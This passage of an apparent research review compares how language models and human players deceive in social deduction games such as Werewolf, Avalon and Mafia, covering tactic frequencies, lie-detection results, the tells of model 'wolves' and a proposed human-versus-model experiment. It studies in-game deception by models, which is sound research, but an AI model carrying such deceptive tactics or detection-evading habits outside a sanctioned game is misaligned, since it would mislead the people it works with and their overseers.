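About half of the utterances in the research recordings and 38 per cent of those on YouTube contained none of these tactics. The human utterances averaged 8 to 11 words, depending on the tactic. A model that accuses, defends or presents evidence in every message would differ from these players, but its messages might also be several times as long, which would leave more room for tactics.

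The two groups of people used a similar mix of tactics. The Euclidean distance between the groups, calculated from each tactic's share of all labels, is only 0.05. This is a rough baseline for model results that use the same six labels.

Lai and colleagues do not separate werewolves from villagers or true statements from false ones, so their figures don't measure how often people deceived each other. "I was a villager" gets the same label whoever says it. They also tested whether each player's mix of tactics, together with the voter's starting role, could predict votes. The predictions were barely better than chance, scoring 54.7 on a measure where guessing scores 50. Giving evidence protected players from votes more than any other tactic.

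### Human deception in Avalon

*Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) includes deception labels for 20 six-player online games, in which 30 people sent 2,384 messages. The players labelled each of their own messages with one of eight persuasion strategies. Evil players' untruthful messages have a second label: commission (saying something false), omission or influence (managing how others see the speaker).

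Stepputtis and colleagues chart the mix of persuasion strategies but give no percentages. They report that evil players who lied more often were better at identifying Merlin. They suggest that Merlin revealed himself by trying to correct the lies. Such lies can help evil players win even if nobody believes them. Evil won by naming Merlin in nine of the 20 games.

The deception labels cover only evil players, but good players lie too. In Avalon, for example, Merlin may claim to be Percival, another good character, to avoid being identified. Using only evil players' labels would therefore underestimate how much people deceive each other in Avalon. *CSP4SDG* (2025) divides human Avalon and Mafia games by whether any good player made a false claim about a hidden role. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) tries to detect deception in individual messages instead of inferring it from a player's role.

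### Model results to set beside the human ones

Very few model results use labels that match these human records. Saad and colleagues point out that earlier work labels human strategies and marks individual statements for deception, but doesn't link what players say to why they say it. The deception labels they cite come from Agarwal and colleagues' Werewolf games between models, so there are no matching labels for human players. Saad and colleagues' own Avalon corpus doesn't provide a comparison either, because its tactics came from a script.

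The closest available match to Lai and colleagues' recordings of human players is Jin and colleagues' record of GPT-4's choices in One Night Ultimate Werewolf, the game played in most of those recordings. The table combines the honest and deceptive forms of each GPT-4 tactic and compares them with the labels for human players. It counts human players' statements about their own roles as evidence because GPT-4's evidence category included such statements.

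| Tactic | People, all roles | GPT-4 as villager | GPT-4 as werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 34.7% | 60.8% | 48.4% |
| Accusation | 33.8% | 34.0% | 36.1% |
| Defence | 31.5% | 5.2% | 15.5% |

Among the three tactics compared, GPT-4 used accusation in about the same proportion as people did, but it presented more evidence and defended itself or others much less. Its distance from people on these tactics was 0.37 as a villager and 0.21 as a werewolf, compared with 0.07 between the two groups of people.

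These distances probably overstate the difference in behaviour. GPT-4 picked one tactic before each speech, while human coders labelled what people said, one short utterance at a time. A person might say "No, I didn't" five times in a minute, and each denial could count as a defence, whereas GPT-4 might include the same denial in a longer speech that counts only as evidence. The human figures also pool all the roles, so they can't show whether human werewolves defend themselves more than GPT-4 does when it plays a werewolf.

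The Mafia transcripts are better suited to this comparison because Kao and colleagues copied the rules of Ibraheem and colleagues' games, and both sets of transcripts are public. Coders could label accusations, claims of ignorance and invented motives in both sets, and report how often each tactic appears per message and per word. They could also compare mafiosi with bystanders within each set, which would help separate deceivers' tactics from the way GPT-4o or a hurried human player normally talks.

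## Whether models overplay the deceiver

A model can overplay the deceiver by using a tactic more often than people do, as GPT-4o would if coders found more invented motives in its Mafia transcripts than in people's. It can also tell the same lies more dramatically, or rely on a few showy tricks where people use many. A model could do one of these without the others, so each needs its own measurement.

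### Three meanings of exaggeration

One way a model can overplay the deceiver is by using dramatic tactics more often than people do in the same situation. To measure this, researchers would first have to list the dramatic tactics, such as invented sightings, false claims to be the seer and betrayals planned several turns ahead. They should fix the list before seeing any results, or they may label as dramatic whatever the model does most. They could then count these tactics per game, per opportunity and, because models often write much longer messages than people, per word.

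Exaggeration in intensity means using the same tactic more strongly. One impostor might say "I was in Medbay", and another "I was in Medbay the whole time, I swear, and I would never betray this crew." Each has told one false alibi, so counting false alibis wouldn't distinguish them. Raters who don't know who wrote the messages could instead score their intensity from 0 to 3.

Those scores should cover only messages that contain the tactic. Suppose people deny something in 20 per cent of their messages and a model does so in 40 per cent, and every denial scores 1.5. The average over all messages is then 0.3 for people and 0.6 for the model, which makes the model seem twice as intense even though its denials are no stronger.

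Exaggeration in range means drawing on fewer tactics, as a caricature reduces someone to a few features. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each tactic, the effective number of tactics is:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

A player who uses four tactics equally often has an effective number of 4, while one who uses a single tactic 70 per cent of the time and three others 10 per cent each has 1.9. Researchers should calculate this for individual players as well as for groups, because a group's pooled results can look very varied even when each player has one favourite tactic.

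### Why models might overact

The main reason to expect exaggeration is that models may learn about deception mostly from the exceptional cases that people write down. People rarely write about a werewolf who says little and loses on the first day, and strategy guide writers choose moves worth teaching. Any estimate of how far such sources outweigh ordinary chat in the training data is a guess.

The prompt could strengthen the effect. "Werewolf" and "impostor" are already names for villains, and half of the meeting prompts in MineAmongUs also called the impostor "a skilled liar". The impostors described this way won no more often than the others.

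Research on simulated people gives this argument some support. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) define a caricature as a portrayal that exaggerates its subject's distinctive features. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as various kinds of people. To check whether a portrayal was distinctive, they trained a classifier to tell, for example, comments written as a conservative from comments written as an unspecified person on the same topic.

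They then measured exaggeration on a line between two reference points. At one end was an unspecified person discussing the topic, and at the other was the simulated person with no topic to discuss. If s is a text's position on this line, and s₀ and s₁ are the positions of the two reference points, the score is:

exaggeration = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

The same method could work for Werewolf. Suppose an unspecified player discussing Raj's vote scores 0.1, a werewolf with no particular topic scores 0.5, and a werewolf discussing Raj's vote scores 0.4. The exaggeration is (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1), or 0.75, which means the werewolf discussing Raj's vote sounds mostly like a generic werewolf and only a little like someone discussing the vote.

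Cheng and colleagues found more exaggeration on broad topics, such as health, than on specific questions. If the same is true in games, models should overact most on the first day, when nobody has much evidence to discuss. But the researchers measured exaggeration against GPT-4's own writing, so a high score doesn't show that a portrayal is more extreme than a real person would be.

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with people in a dispute between a buyer and a seller over a jersey bought online for a sick nephew. The human data came from 248 conversations. Prompts gave the models personalities sampled from the distribution among the human participants. All three models got worse results when their assigned personalities were more agreeable, whereas no personality trait reliably predicted people's results.

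The personality descriptions given to the models may therefore have affected their behaviour more directly than people's temperaments affect theirs. Some of this difference could come from measurement, since a questionnaire captures a person's agreeableness imperfectly, while a prompt specifies exactly how agreeable the model should be. The disputes also had no hidden roles, so they are only indirect evidence of how models play werewolves.

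### Why training might tone the performance down

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, polite and honest, which could make them timid when they play a deceiver. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites evidence that training on human feedback often reduces the variety of a model's language. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes interviews with teachers who had tutored simulated students. The students used uniformly complex language and showed little emotional response.

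In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), even describing players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions of language models. In the study, 214 national security experts played a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of players in the same game. The models chose some more aggressive actions than the experts did, but their simulated discussions kept up a "farcical harmony".

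If the label "aggressive sociopath" has so little effect, the label "werewolf" might not have much either. But the wargame models are old, and one model wrote the dialogue for a whole team, which may have smoothed over disagreements. Personality descriptions did affect the results in Kwon and colleagues' disputes, where a separate model instance played each side.

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well models play villains. They asked models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and had LLM judges score how well each performance fitted the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous characters to 3.14 for flawed but good ones, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Among villains, portrayals of hypocritical, deceitful and selfish characters received some of the heaviest penalties.

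One scene shows what went wrong. In the original story, the scheming queen Maeve tries to seduce King Erawan so he will let her into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while Zhipu's GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but their results fit that explanation only loosely. They point to the low villain scores of Anthropic's Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, yet Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3 scored even lower. Loyalty in virtuous characters also received slightly larger penalties than manipulativeness in villains, and there is no obvious reason why safety training would make a model avoid portraying loyalty.

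The shouting match supports both sides of the debate. Claude made the villains less cunning, which fits the flattening argument, but also louder. A model could therefore deceive less than a human player and still seem more villainous.

Both arguments also predict that models will use a narrow range of tactics, because a caricature uses a few typical features and training that reduces variety leaves fewer ways to speak. Finding a narrow range would therefore not show which argument is right.

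### Wolves and villagers in Chinese Werewolf

*Tells of a Lying Machine* is the most detailed study of how deceivers talk differently from other players. It covers 150 games of Chinese Werewolf and 12 models. Each game had 12 players, including three ordinary wolves and four ordinary villagers. The main comparison uses only these two roles, because players with special powers have different things to talk about. It includes 1,394 messages from wolves and 1,791 from villagers. The platform cut off every speech at 240 characters.

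Three people who didn't know the speakers' roles rated 392 of the messages on six behaviours, using a scale from 0 to 3. The table shows how much higher wolves scored, after adjusting for message length and which model was speaking.

| Behaviour | Wolves minus villagers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overcompensation (too much defensive explanation) | +0.417 | 0.274 to 0.560 |
| Trust performance (presenting oneself as reliable or fair) | +0.318 | 0.180 to 0.456 |
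| Self-reference | +0.256 | 0.092 to 0.421 |
| Emotional overload | +0.190 | 0.054 to 0.327 |
| Hollow appeals (calls for trust instead of evidence) | +0.077 | −0.055 to 0.209 |
| Certainty projection (confidence with little basis) | −0.048 | −0.125 to 0.030 |

The raters agreed closely, so the differences probably don't come from careless scoring. But the researchers had kept the top four behaviours partly because language models scored wolves higher on them in an earlier test. The table is therefore better evidence that wolves over-explain than that over-explaining is their most distinctive behaviour.

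The differences are also modest. On the overcompensation scale, where 1 means a little extra justification and 2 means noticeably over-explaining one's innocence or logic, the average gap is less than half a point. Because the average includes messages with no over-explaining, the gap could mean that wolves over-explain more often, more intensely or both.

The study also counted words from 12 lists. Wolves used more words expressing both certainty and uncertainty, so they weren't simply more confident. They also used fewer aggressive words, by 0.122 per 100 words, or roughly one fewer in every 820.

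Wolves scored higher on the emotion list (+0.139), but nearly all of the difference came from the Chinese word "tai", meaning "too". Without that word, the difference fell to +0.002. Speakers use "tai" in calm judgments as well as emotional ones, and one wolf used it in a phrase meaning "does not really support". The list's scores also correlated only weakly (0.16) with the human ratings of emotional overload. The evidence that wolves are more emotional therefore comes from the raters, who found a small difference.

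The aggression result could depend on particular words too, because the researchers report removing words one at a time only for the emotion list. Villagers may also have more reason to attack others, since they win by finding wolves, while a wolf may prefer to avoid conflict.

Wolves who talked about the seer's role may be an exception. In a preliminary check, wolf-side messages containing seer-related words scored higher for certainty and aggression than real seers' messages. This might mean wolves overplay the role when they impersonate the seer. But the check selected messages by keyword, so some of these wolves may have been discussing the seer without claiming to be one.

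The cues that gave the wolves away were subtle. Five LLM judges, each shown a few labelled examples, identified a speaker's role from a single message with 61 to 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The study's main limitation is that it has no human players. It shows that models talk differently as wolves than as villagers, as many people would. Human wolves might over-explain less than these models, or much more.

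### Changing the assigned identity and goal

In ordinary games, wolves and villagers also differ in what they know and what has happened to them. To hold the situation fixed, *Tells of a Lying Machine* took 200 points in the games where a villager had been about to speak. Six models saw the preceding public messages and wrote the next one under each of three instructions:

- the player is an ordinary villager and should speak normally;
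- the player is really a wolf but wants to speak as an ordinary villager;
- the player is really a wolf and needs to avoid suspicion.

This produced 3,600 messages. Models told to be a wolf speaking as a villager used more words expressing certainty than models told to be villagers (+0.164 per 100 words). They also hedged more (+0.098) and referred to themselves more (+0.072). They used more emotional language (+0.095), but the whole effect again depended on "tai". Models told to be a wolf trying to avoid suspicion showed similar differences.

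Comparing the first two instructions shows how a model's imitation of a villager differs from the way it ordinarily plays one. A wolf in these games has to pass as innocent, so if it overacts, it is more likely to exaggerate innocence than menace. Extra reassurance and hedging are consistent with this, as are the human ratings for overcompensation and trust performance.

Aggressive language barely changed under either wolf instruction, so telling a model that it is a wolf doesn't seem to make it noticeably more hostile or gentler. The lower aggression in the real games may come from what wolves know or how their games unfold.

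However, the instructions changed both the player's identity and its goal. A villager told to avoid suspicion might also hedge and talk about itself, since innocent players want to survive the vote too. The experiment didn't include such a villager, so it can't show whether the word "wolf" caused the change.

### How the evidence bears on each meaning

There is little evidence that models deceive more often than people do. In the house sale, which is the clearest matched comparison of a deceptive tactic, no model invented alternatives clearly more often than people did. The Chinese Werewolf study provides no evidence on this question because it didn't check whether any message was true.

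The ratings of model wolves suggest a mild tendency to protest their innocence too strongly, but nobody has applied the same scale to human wolves. Kao and colleagues' Mafia detector identified GPT-4o's mafiosi slightly less often than human ones. This is weak evidence against conspicuous overacting, since a player who overacts should be easier to catch.

But a model could overact in every role. In one game, the detector labeled an innocent player, Ronny, as mafia, citing his defensiveness and his attempts to redirect suspicion. If GPT-4o's bystanders also sound defensive, its mafiosi can overact and still be hard to detect. Detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how intense either group is by human standards.

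The evidence that models use a narrow range of tactics is better, although it mostly concerns ordinary argument. In Kwon and colleagues' dispute, people used the most balanced mix of strategies. They usually began with facts and moved on to proposals and concessions, whereas most of the models favoured proposals from the start. Gemini 2.0 Flash never used two of the strategies. In the house sale, models rarely asked what the other side needed, and the Among Them players used no humour, sarcasm or self-deprecation.

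The earlier comparison of GPT-4 with people in One Night Ultimate Werewolf gives a similar result. Across evidence, accusation and defence, the effective number of tactics was 3.0 for people, 2.6 for GPT-4 as a werewolf and 2.1 for GPT-4 as a villager. On this measure, GPT-4 used a wider range of tactics as a deceiver than as an honest player, which doesn't suggest that the werewolf role reduced it to a stereotype. The figures are rough because the two sets of labels cover different units.

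In both games, the human figures also combine data from many people, while each model's figures come from one system. People could therefore look more varied as a group even if each person used fewer tactics than the model.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would compare people and models in the same position. For example, each game of text-based Werewolf could have seven human players and an eighth player who is sometimes a person and sometimes a model. The seven would know that a model might be playing but not which player it was, because people may lie more readily to a program. The eighth player would sometimes be a werewolf and sometimes a villager, and everyone would have the same rules, time limits and maximum message length.

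Having both roles matters because models have habits that have nothing to do with deception. If W and V are the average scores of werewolves and villagers, the exaggeration specific to the deceiver role is:

E = (W_model − V_model) − (W_human − V_human)

In the Chinese games, the first difference was 0.417 for overcompensation. E would be about +0.3 if the human difference were 0.1, meaning the models overplay the role, and about −0.2 if it were 0.6, meaning they underplay it. Even if the human difference were measured as precisely, E would have a margin of error of about 0.2, so a firm answer would probably need more than 392 messages from each side.

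An easier first step would be to find human games with the same rules and rate their messages on the existing scale. The study's logs and code are public, so other researchers could have the same raters score both sets of messages.

The experiment should also vary the prompt. Different versions could call the two sides Team A and Team B, use the word "werewolf", ask the model to play a master manipulator, or describe an ordinary person playing with friends. Separate conditions could tell both villagers and werewolves to avoid suspicion, to separate the effect of the assigned role from the effect of trying to avoid suspicion.

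Some prompts should include detailed personal profiles, because findings about their effects conflict. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that richer descriptions made simulated people less distinct from one another. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that more detailed and realistic profiles brought the distribution of personalities closer to human norms. Both could be right, since a group can match human averages while its members respond to the game in much the same way.

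Finally, the researchers would need three human baselines. Ordinary players would show what a typical group does. Experts, such as tournament players, would show which tactics come with skill. Televised players would show what deception looks like when producers choose the cast and edit out the dull parts. Edited programmes can't give fair counts of tactics per game, so the researchers would need to use full recordings or limit that comparison to the intensity and mix of tactics.

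A model that resembled ordinary players in the frequency, intensity and range of its deception would not be exaggerating. If it invented more evidence than ordinary players but about as much as experts, skill would be a better explanation than exaggeration. If it were closer to the televised players than to either of the other groups, that would support the idea that models learn deception from its most dramatic examples. If it resembled the televised players only when the prompt asked it to play a werewolf or a master manipulator, and not when the prompt used the labels Team A and Team B, the exaggeration would be largely a response to the role names.
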